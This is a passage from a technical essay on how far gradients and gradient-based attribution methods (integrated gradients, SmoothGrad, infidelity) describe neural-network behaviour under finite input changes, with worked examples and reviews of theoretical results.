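Proposition 3 covers every differentiable function that stays within ε of some linear function. Such functions can have tiny but steep wiggles, so two of them with nearly equal values can have entirely different slopes. The gradient is therefore not informative on this class, however small ε is. This is perhaps the most useful of the negative results, because someone who hears that a model is "practically linear" might read its gradient as a list of coefficients.

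Proposition 4 extends the result to all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. The same proof covers both propositions:

1. Draw n random inputs and labels, and let g be a candidate that fits the labels best before the user sees the gradient.
2. With probability 1, none of the random inputs is exactly x, so some small ball around x contains none of them.
3. Replace g with f in the inner half of the ball, leave g alone outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between.

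The new function has the same gradient as f at x and the same values as g at all n random inputs. It fits the labels as well as g did, so knowing the gradient does not reduce the complexity.

The replacement can be made around many inputs at once. Günther and colleagues note that their negative results hold however many uninformative explanations a user collects. They also prove the result for polynomials of unlimited degree, so even having derivatives of every order is not enough to make a function's gradient informative.

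These theorems are consistent with the gradient describing local behaviour correctly. The complexity doesn't measure local accuracy because it depends only on values at randomly drawn inputs, and a random input has no chance of landing infinitely close to x. Günther and colleagues call their gradient results "somewhat obvious" in hindsight.

### What a bound on curvature provides

As with the sensitivity test in the previous section, a limit on the length of the gradient is not enough. Günther and colleagues add the condition that the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. For twice-differentiable functions, β limits the size of the Hessian. When both limits hold, gradients are informative at every interior input (Proposition 6).

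The bound on the linearisation error follows from the integral for R(δ) in the first section. After a fraction t of the step, the input has moved a distance t|δ|, so the gradient has changed by at most βt|δ|. Multiplying by the length of the step and adding up gives

|R(δ)| ≤ ∫₀¹ βt|δ|² dt = β|δ|²/2.

Now take a step of length s in the direction of the gradient g. The first-order prediction is a rise of |g|s, and the actual change is at least |g|s − βs²/2. This is positive for every s below

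2|g|/β,

so within this radius the gradient is sure to predict the correct sign. With |g| = 2 and β = 10, the radius is 0.4.

| Length of the step along the gradient | First-order prediction | Largest possible error | Range of the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.072 to 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 to 1.6 |

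Keeping the error within 10% of the predicted change, rather than only getting the sign right, limits the step to 0.04. The radius for a correct sign cannot be extended using |g| and β alone, because the function 2s − 5s², which has a slope of 2 at s = 0 and a second derivative of −10, returns to its starting value at s = 0.4.

The radius is shorter for steps in other directions. For a step at an angle θ to the gradient, the first-order prediction and the radius both shrink by a factor of cos θ. At 60 degrees the radius in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and at right angles there is no guarantee about the sign. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so for a random direction cos θ is typically about 1/388, which reduces the radius to about 0.001. An edit chosen for its meaning, without reference to the gradient, could easily be close to a right angle too.

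A curvature bound also makes a zero gradient useful. If g = 0, the output can change by at most β|δ|²/2, so with β = 10 no step of length 0.1 changes it by more than 0.05. A saturated network can still change a lot under a longer step, but the bound sets a minimum length for that step.

The proof of Proposition 6 relies on the same inequality. If the gradient is not zero, there is a narrow cone of inputs, uphill from x and close to it, in which every function with this gradient has a value above f(x). Suppose all n random inputs fall in this cone and all their labels are −1. Every function with the known gradient fits these labels poorly because its outputs are too high. Before the user saw the gradient, the mirror image 2f(x) − f was also a candidate, and it fits better because it goes down wherever f goes up. Such draws are rare but have positive probability. On all other draws, the smaller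 set of candidates cannot fit better than the larger one, so knowing the gradient lowers the average agreement. When the gradient is zero, the proof compares the remaining candidates with functions that have a definite downward slope at x.

But Proposition 6 gives little indication of how useful a gradient is, because any reduction in complexity counts as informative. It holds for both β = 10 and β = 1 billion, even though the safe radius in the second case is only 4 billionths when |g| = 2. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe the gradient as very informative at β = 0, where the function is linear, and uninformative in the limit of infinite β, but leave open which values in between are good enough for practical use.

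The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The sigmoid's slope changes by at most about 0.096 per unit of log-odds, so β = 0.096. At z = 8, where the slope is 0.000335, the safe radius is only about 0.007. Yet the sigmoid rises everywhere, so the gradient gives the correct sign for steps of any length. The radius is so small because β is set where the slope changes fastest, which is far from z = 8.

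### Certifying stability around one input

Proposition 9 of Günther and colleagues requires a curvature bound only near the input x. The provider of the explanation supplies the gradient at x, along with a radius r and a rate β such that, within r of x, the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Günther and colleagues call this a "locally stable" explanation and prove that it is informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients, even if the functions curve sharply elsewhere. There is a positive probability that all the random inputs fall within r of x, where the argument for Proposition 6 applies.

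Some of this information comes from the certificate rather than the gradient, because a user who knows only r and β can already rule out functions that bend sharply near x.

Certificates matter especially for ReLU networks, because Proposition 6 does not cover them. No finite β holds across a border where the gradient jumps. Inside an activation region, however, a certificate with β = 0 is valid up to the nearest border, and one can calculate the distance to that border from Chu and colleagues' inequalities.

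In the original two-input network, the border nearest to (0.1, 0) is the line x₁ = 0, so r = 0.1. The certificate guarantees that the score equals 1 − x₁ within that distance. This radius is too small to reach the bend at x₂ = 0.2, let alone the nearest flip, which is 0.412 away. With the four-unit bump added, the nearest border is 0.00003 away. A user who sees that radius next to the gradient of (99, 0) has good reason to ignore the gradient when planning an edit.

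A related result by Günther and colleagues covers functions that are linear on each cell of a fixed grid. Gradients are informative about these functions if the user knows the grid in advance. For a ReLU network, the user would have to know the activation regions, and the bump works by adding regions the user doesn't know about.

A certificate can also extend across borders if it limits how far the gradient moves from its starting value g. Suppose the gradient differs from g by at most J everywhere along the step. The same integral then shows that the linearisation error is at most J|δ|, so the predicted sign is correct for a step along the gradient if J is less than |g|. The gradient can jump at many borders as long as it stays within this bound.

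### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

One objection is that nobody trains a network to contain a bump like the one above. No training procedure would produce many of the possible differentiable functions, so a theorem about all of them may not apply to the networks people use. Günther and colleagues themselves mention that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist.

They accept that restricting the class of functions changes the result, but argue that someone must then state the restriction. Unless the developer asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable, they write, "one cannot deduce any tangible information from these explanations". The gradient at one point can't establish either property, because the two-input network with the bump could have the same output and gradient there as a linear model.

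Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, answer the objection more directly. In their example, a bank explains to an applicant why it refused her a loan. They reply that even if a bank is unlikely to use a strangely shaped decision function, the applicant "cannot take this for granted". They propose that the bank, which has access to the model, should issue a card with each explanation. The card would describe in plain language the range of inputs over which the explanation holds. It must include the size of that range, because an explanation that holds only for tiny changes is of no use to most people.

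The 2026 paper develops cards for counterfactuals and for SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. A card for a gradient would presumably contain the radius and the rate from Proposition 9. But Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a good explanation, so an informative card could still fail to answer the applicant's question.

Someone also has to check that the provider's statement is true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an outside auditor who can ask for a model's decisions and explanations at many inputs and test whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Random queries would rarely find the bump, which affects a strip of width 0.00012. If x₁ ranges over one unit, about one query in 8,300 lands in the strip. With 100 features and a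 bump confined to a tenth of the range of each, the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. An auditor who has the weights has a much easier task, at least for a small ReLU network, because they can calculate where the region borders are.

The objection is harder to answer in a statistical form. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, a function is either a candidate or not, and no candidate is more probable than another. Suppose that in 99% of trained image classifiers, the gradient correctly predicts the sign of the output change for steps of length 0.1. The gradient would then be good evidence about such a step, even if it left the complexity of the candidate set unchanged, and the theorems do not exclude this. But the 99% figure would have to come from measurements on similar networks, at inputs and step sizes like those the user cares about, so this too is a restriction that someone must state and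 check.

The framework also fits developers less well than loan applicants. Günther and colleagues say that their results apply to a developer debugging her own model. But a developer who has the weights already knows the function exactly. Her class of candidates contains one function, so by the paper's definition no explanation could be informative for her, even a fully accurate one. She lacks a quick way to find out what the function does, and Rademacher complexity doesn't measure how much computation an explanation saves. She can find the effect of a particular edit by running the network on the edited input, without using the gradient.

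## The case for averaging gradients over a path or a neighbourhood

Because a single gradient can be a poor guide to finite changes, some researchers average gradients from many inputs. Integrated gradients averages them along a line from a baseline to the input, and SmoothGrad averages them over random points around the input. Each average describes some finite change exactly, though that change may not be the one the user has in mind.

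### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened in the absence of the cause. They represent absence by a baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

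The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The factor in front is the feature's total change along that line. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points on the line.

The attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. To derive it, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

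g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the integrated gradients. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), so

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues, citing Lerma and Lucas, point out that this condition is too weak. For example, min(x₁, x₂) is differentiable almost everywhere but has no gradient at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Completeness holds if f is continuously differentiable, or if f has a limited slope and is differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

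Completeness solves the simple case of saturation from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line to x and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a symmetry condition and the "dummy" axiom, which gives zero attribution to any feature that doesn't affect the function's output.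 These results determine which method to use if one wants those axioms to hold, but they don't show that the attributions predict the effects of editing the input.

### The one change that a path describes

Integrated gradients assigns each input feature a share of the change in a network's output when the whole baseline is replaced by the whole input. These attributions sum exactly to that change, a property called completeness. Completeness alone doesn't determine the individual attributions, because it is a single equation in d unknowns, one for each feature.

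An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how attributions can mislead when read one at a time. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the features could change, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. But whichever answer one prefers, setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as setting x₁ to 0 does, so an attribution of zero does not mean that removing the feature has no effect.

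The two-input network from the first section gives a similar result. With the usual baseline of zeros, the line from (0, 0) to the input (0.1, 0) stays in a single activation region, where the gradient is (−1, 0). The attributions are therefore 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They satisfy completeness, because they sum to the change in score from 1 at the baseline to 0.9 at the input. Yet x₂ is the feature that can flip the decision on its own. Integrated gradients gives it zero attribution, as the plain gradient did, because the score responds to x₂ only above 0.2 and x₂ stays at 0 along the line.

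The attribution for x₂ would be zero for any network, because the factor x₂ − x₂′ is zero. The same applies to every black pixel when the baseline is a black image.

The attributions depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0.6, 0.5), where the score is −0.7, they are +0.4 for x₁ and +1.2 for x₂. Now x₂ gets most of the credit, but the attribution for x₁ has changed sign. It is positive because the score is 0.4 higher with x₁ at 0.1 than at 0.6. Raising x₁ from 0.1 therefore lowers the score, even though the positive sign could be read to mean the opposite.

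### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues introduced the neighbourhood average in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), where each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists two problems the method was meant to solve, saturation and gradients that fluctuate from point to point. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as a clearer map whose attributions are slightly less precise locally.

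Let f_σ(x) be the network's average output over all noisy copies of x. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so with enough samples SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the blurred function f_σ. This holds only if the software averages signed gradients. Some versions take absolute values or normalise each map before averaging, and their result is not the gradient of f_σ.

Blurring greatly reduces the effect of the bump that undermined the plain gradient in the previous section. Integration by parts shows that adding a disturbance no larger than η to f changes each entry of SmoothGrad by at most about 0.8η/σ. The bump in the two-input network had η = 0.003 and shifted the gradient by 100, but with σ = 0.1 it can shift SmoothGrad by at most about 0.024. This bound applies to the exact average, and a finite sample can exceed it. With 50 noisy copies, there is about a 2% chance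 that one lands on the bump, which would shift the average by 2.

Integrated gradients has only part of this protection. It ignores the same bump, because by completeness the rises and falls along the line cancel, but small ripples across the line can still produce large attributions. For example, sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/k never exceeds 1/k in magnitude, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. But its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients assigns +1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂.

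SmoothGrad also finds x₂ in the two-input network, if there is enough noise:

| Noise σ | Average slope for x₁ | Average slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| 0.4 | −0.44 | −1.23 |

At σ = 0.1 the first feature looks about nine times as important as the second, but at σ = 0.4 the second looks almost three times as important as the first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rows describe changes of different sizes. The last row is unreliable for small changes. It predicts that raising x₂ by 0.15 will lower the score by about 0.19, but the score stays the same.

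*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the sharpest maps. People chose that range by looking at the maps, not by matching it to an edit. Even 10% noise is a sizeable change, typically moving a 224 × 224 colour image a tenth of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The noise also goes in random directions, whereas an edit such as painting out an object changes neighbouring pixels together.

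### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the choice of changes explicit. A user first specifies a probability distribution for the perturbation I, which is the amount to subtract from the input. An attribution Φ predicts that this will lower the output by I·Φ. The infidelity of Φ is the average squared error of that prediction:

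INFD(Φ) = average over I of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

Finding the Φ with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression of output changes on input changes. If the average of the matrix IIᵀ is invertible, the solution is

Φ* = (average of IIᵀ)⁻¹ · average of I(f(x) − f(x − I)).

Yeh and colleagues write the second average in terms of integrated gradients, since I·IG equals f(x) − f(x − I) when IG is the average gradient between x − I and x. They prove that several familiar methods are optimal for particular distributions:

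- If I is always the full difference between the input and a baseline, the best attributions are those that satisfy completeness. There are many of them, all with an infidelity of zero.
- If I changes one feature at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero, the best attribution tends to the plain gradient.
- If I removes one feature at a time completely, the best attribution, multiplied by the input, is the result of occlusion, i.e. of deleting each feature and recording the change.
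- If I removes random groups of features with certain probabilities, the best attribution, multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value.

SmoothGrad is also a special case of Φ*. When I is Gaussian noise, the average of IIᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix, and integration by parts turns the formula for Φ* into the average gradient. The entries in the table above are therefore the best linear predictions for Gaussian changes of each size.

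These results imply that no attribution is best for every purpose. In the two-input network, if the changes of interest raise one of the two features by 0.1, the best attribution is (−1, 0). If they raise one feature by 0.9, the best attribution is about (−0.44, −3.11). Each makes no errors on the changes it is best for. Using (−1, 0) for the larger changes gives an infidelity of about 4, mostly because it predicts no effect from raising x₂, although the score falls by 2.8.

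Even the best attribution for a distribution of changes may be poor. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, with changes of +1 and −1 equally likely, the best attribution is 0, which predicts no change in the output, although either change raises it by 1. The user could detect this error from the infidelity, which is 1 here, whereas a gradient includes no measure of its error. But estimating the infidelity requires running the network on many changed inputs, which already gives the effects of those changes.

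Yeh and colleagues report that attributions they optimised for infidelity scored better than existing ones, as expected when the same distribution is used for optimisation and scoring. One of their distributions removes square patches from an image, because they reason that deleting scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. This seems closer to a change a person would make, but someone still has to choose the patch size and replacement colour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise treats the distribution as part of the definition of infidelity, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same distribution.

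### Weighting the part of the path where the output changes

Integrated gradients gives every point on the line equal weight, including long stretches where the output is saturated. Walker and colleagues argue that gradients from those stretches add noise to the map. Their method, integrated decision gradients, multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point:

IDG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i)(df/dα) dα.

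They also take more samples where the output changes fast. In one of their examples, the score rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line, and 31 of the 50 samples fall there.

Walker and colleagues tested integrated decision gradients on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, with three trained networks. One of their four measures, the deletion test, blackens pixels from highest to lowest attribution and averages the predicted probability of the class along the way. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. On the ResNet-101 network, integrated gradients scored 0.181 and integrated decision gradients 0.108. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better, and the scores were 0.498 and 0.592. The new method beat integrated gradients and three other path methods on all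 four measures for all three networks.

This is fairly good evidence that equal weighting wastes information, at least for ranking pixels. The comparison did not include the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, so it doesn't show that paths are better than single gradients. The deletion test also ends at a black image, which is the method's own baseline, so it tests the method on the change it was built to describe.

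The weighting breaks completeness and linearity, although Walker and colleagues say their method satisfies both under the same assumptions as integrated gradients. The attributions sum to the integral of (df/dα)² instead of the integral of df/dα. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the sum is 2, but the output changes by only 1. Linearity fails because doubling the score quadruples every attribution. When the output falls along the line, the weight is also negative and reverses the signs. In the two-input network with a zero baseline, x₁ gets an attribution of +0.01, which has the wrong sign for the change from the baseline, and x₂, the decisive feature, still gets 0.

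### How far complete attributions can stray from the gradient

If the network is smooth enough, averaging changes little. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy completeness, give zero to any feature that the function ignores, and are linear, so that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions. They prove that every such method gives, for a twice continuously differentiable f,

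φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, x₀ is any chosen point and R is the remainder of the Taylor expansion around x₀. With x₀ = x and a zero baseline, the first term is the gradient times the input.

The proof splits f into its tangent at x₀ plus R, and the attribution splits in the same way by linearity. The tangent is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each, so the other two axioms fully determine its attribution. Each feature must get its slope times its distance from the baseline.

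Taimeskhanov and Garreau then bound the second term. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the Hessian's norm never exceeds M, the length of φ(x, R) is at most L·d·M/2, where L is a constant that limits how much the attribution can change when the function changes slightly. For a linear model, M is zero and all these methods reduce to the gradient times the distance from the baseline.

Integrated gradients has no finite L, as the function sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/k shows, so the bound doesn't apply to it as stated. A direct calculation gives a similar result, though. The gradient at a point on the line differs from the gradient at x by at most M times the distance between them, and averaging this along the line limits the remainder to

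M · |x − x′| · (largest |x_i − x′_i|) / 2.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this could be as much as 194M, so the bound is useful only if the curvature is very small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the network slightly, then shrinking the smoothing to zero. But as the smoothing shrinks, the Hessian at the creases grows without limit, and so does the bound.

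The condition on curvature is therefore the same one that sceptics demand of a single gradient. When M is small enough for the remainder not to matter, the plain gradient works about as well as a path average. A path average can differ greatly from the gradient when M is large, but the theorem does not show that it is better.

### Why completeness doesn't settle nearby behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a complete and linear attribution can reveal how a model behaves near the input. Suppose a user must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two behaviours, such as rising or falling, the output shows as feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. Theorem 3.3 shows that the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, plus the worst-case chance when the second is true, is at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

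The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must have some weight outside the range of interest for feature j, and the class of models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably sized ReLU networks meet the second condition. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result, requiring that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in this sense.

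The construction uses a model that depends only on feature j. Linearity reduces the problem to one dimension, and completeness then makes the attribution equal to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The function can behave in any way near the input, because one can adjust it outside that region until the baseline average gives the desired attribution.

For example, suppose the network has a single input feature with value 1, the baseline is 0, and the range of interest is 0.8 to 1.2.

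- The first model equals x inside the range. Below it, the model runs in a straight line from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8.
- The second model equals 2 − x inside the range. Below it, the model runs in a straight line from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8.

Both models output 1 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline, so every complete method gives an attribution of 0.5 for both. But their gradients at the input are +1 and −1, so the plain gradient distinguishes them.

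Proposition 3.6 applies the theorem to the sensitivity test described earlier and holds however small the range is. Its proof compares models that are flat near the input with models that have a slope of 1 there, so the gradient is enough to distinguish them.

Theorem 3.3 is an argument against averaging over a path, but it doesn't cover SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad isn't complete. SmoothGrad's average depends mainly on points within a few σ of the input in each feature, so a model's behaviour at a distant baseline has little influence on it.

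These are worst-case results. Proposition 3.10 concerns typical behaviour in a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1, and the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1. According to the proposition, the attribution and the gradient have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models.

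In the proof, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/(1 − m). The gradient is na − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/n. The signs therefore differ for every a between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). Since 1/n is at most ½ and 1/(1 − m) is more than 2, this interval contains all values from ½ to 2. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 28.6% of the time.

However, the formula for the attribution is correct only if the baseline has a mean of zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With n = 2 and a baseline that is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the mean is zero, m is 0.64, and the signs differ in about 31% of models. If the baseline is always +0.8, m is still 0.64, but the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs differ in only about 2% of models. This baseline is close to the input and on the same side of zero, so the average slope between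 the two is close to the slope at the input. A path method can therefore be a good guide to local behaviour, but mainly when the path is short.

### A question about the baseline

Defenders of path methods can reply that Bilodeau and colleagues test them for something they were never designed to do. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline from the outset. In the one-feature example, an attribution of 0.5 is correct for both models, because each model's output is 0.5 higher at x = 1 than at x = 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices of this kind, including a reference that specifies "Compared to what?", and propose a checklist for reporting these choices alongside attribution maps.

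The reply is mathematically correct, but many users read attributions as claims about what would happen if the input were edited. Bilodeau and colleagues quote Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and concluded that criteria with values close to zero "had no effect" on overall survival. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so a value near zero may also mean that positive and negative effects cancelled out.

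The choice of baseline is also hard to justify in many applications. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review earlier comparisons and note that black images, noise and blurred images can all seem neutral yet produce very different attributions for the same input. They propose taking the baseline from the decision boundary instead.

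A user who has a specific edit in mind can avoid the problem by making the edited input the baseline. For example, someone studying the effect of a watermark on an X-ray would use the same X-ray without the watermark. Integrated gradients would then give zero to every pixel outside the watermark, and the values for the watermark's pixels would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. Running the network on the two images gives the same total directly. Integrated gradients also divides that total among the watermark's pixels, but as the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed, a pixel's share need not equal the effect of changing that pixel alone.

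## How far the linear approximation reaches in trained networks

How well a single gradient predicts the effect of a finite change depends on how fast the gradient changes around real inputs. Most of the measurements in this section date from 2017 to 2020. They cover image classifiers of that period and a few smaller networks, none of them transformers.

### Bends and kinks

As the input moves, the gradient changes gradually in a network with smooth activation functions and jumps at the borders of activation regions in a ReLU network.

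At (0.1, 0) in the two-input network, the Hessian is zero, but the gradient changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) at the border x₁ = 0, only 0.1 away. Suppose x₁ falls by 0.3, to −0.2. To first order, the score should rise by 0.3. A second-order expansion gives the same prediction because the term it adds, ½ δᵀHδ, is zero. The score actually rises by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 1.

Smoothing out ReLU's kink doesn't help. Suppose we replace ReLU(z) with log(1 + e¹⁰⁰ᶻ)/100, which is almost identical but smooth everywhere. The largest entry of the Hessian at (0.1, 0) is then about −0.0045, so the second-order term changes the prediction by 0.0002, while the error is still about 0.2. A second-order expansion captures only the curvature at the point where it is taken, so measuring how far a linear approximation reaches requires examining the network at other inputs.

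### The distance to the nearest border

Hanin and Rolnick's counts of activation regions do not measure how far a region extends around a typical input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured this distance directly in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. Inside a region, the number z entering each ReLU unit is a linear function of the network's input. The distance from the input to the surface where that unit would switch is therefore |z| / ‖∇z‖, and the smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the nearest border. In the two-input network, the distances for the three units are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.

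For a four-layer fully connected network that classified 98% of MNIST test digits correctly, the median distance from a test image to the border of its linear region was 0.0006. A quarter of the 10,000 test images were within 0.0003 of a border, and the largest distance for any image was 0.0091. No two test images shared a region.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The median distance is less than a sixth of that. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.25, which gives a total distance of about 7, more than 10,000 times the median.

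These figures are for the direction that leaves the region soonest. Lee and colleagues also measured how far any single pixel can change before a unit switches, and found a median of 0.0053, a little over one grey level. In a 784-pixel image, a step in a random direction moves only about 1/28 of its length towards any particular border, but there are many borders it could cross.

Chu and colleagues are right that the gradient gives the exact coefficients of the active linear piece, but here that piece is smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. At least in this network, almost any change a person would make to an image therefore goes outside the piece.

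### Why crossing many borders need not matter

A step that leaves its region does not necessarily have a large linearisation error. Suppose a step of length s crosses K borders, and that at border k, a fraction t_k of the way along, the slope in the direction of the step jumps by j_k. The integral for R from the first section then becomes a sum:

R = s · Σ_k j_k (1 − t_k).

Each jump in slope contributes to the error in proportion to the distance remaining after it. In the two-input network, raising x₁ by 0.9 crosses one border, 4/9 of the way along, where the slope jumps by 1. The formula gives 0.9 × 1 × 5/9 = 0.5, which matches the error found earlier.

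The size and signs of the jumps matter more than their number. For example, a slope might start at 1 and jump by 0.001, up or down, at each of 10,000 evenly spaced borders along a step. The error is five times the predicted change if all the jumps have the same sign, but typically about 6% of it if the signs are random and independent. Jumps can share a sign when a ReLU network approximates a smooth curve such as x², because it does so with many small kinks that all bend upwards.

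To judge the error, we therefore need to know how much the gradient changes over a finite distance. Lee and colleagues measured this for an 18-layer residual network they had trained to recognise photographs from the Caltech-256 collection. They changed each pixel by up to 8/256 of its full range and added up the absolute changes in the gradient's entries. For the median photograph out of 1,024, this total averaged about 777 over random changes, roughly 70% of the 1,118 produced by the worst change a search found. Yet these worst changes altered the network's label for only 42 of the 1,024 photographs.

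Multiplying the worst-case total by the largest pixel change gives a ceiling of about 35 units of score on the linearisation error. This is too high to be useful, since a score difference of 35 corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. The actual error could be far smaller, because the changes in individual gradient entries can cancel when multiplied by the step. The search may also have missed the true worst case, in which case the true ceiling would be higher.

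### Shattered gradients

The most pessimistic results come from untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks with a single input, 200 units in each layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next.

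Their explanation treats the gradient as a sum over paths through the network. Each path runs through one unit in each layer and contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. Because the weights are random with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths whose units are all on for both.

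Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for each of two inputs and a quarter are on for both, as if each unit were independently on with probability ½ for each input. Half the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other. Over L layers, the two inputs share a fraction (½)ᴸ of their active paths, and this is also the correlation between their gradients. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

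Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, keep more of the correlation. If they also use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each unit to a common mean and spread, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For a 100-layer network of this kind, the predicted correlation is 0.1. Multiplying each layer's contribution by 0.1 before adding it raises the predicted correlation to 0.7.

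This theory is limited as evidence about explanations because it applies only to random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Its coin-toss assumption also suits two unrelated images better than an image and a slightly edited copy, which would activate mostly the same units. The test on real photographs has the same limitation because it compared gradients at 256 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Only the single-input experiment compared close neighbours, and it used a network unsuited to real data.

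### Saliency maps that change while the label stays the same

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for images that people could not distinguish from the original and that received the same label, but whose saliency maps were as different as possible. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a pretrained SqueezeNet network. To make each map, they took the absolute value of each entry in the gradient of the predicted class's score and divided it by the sum of these values.

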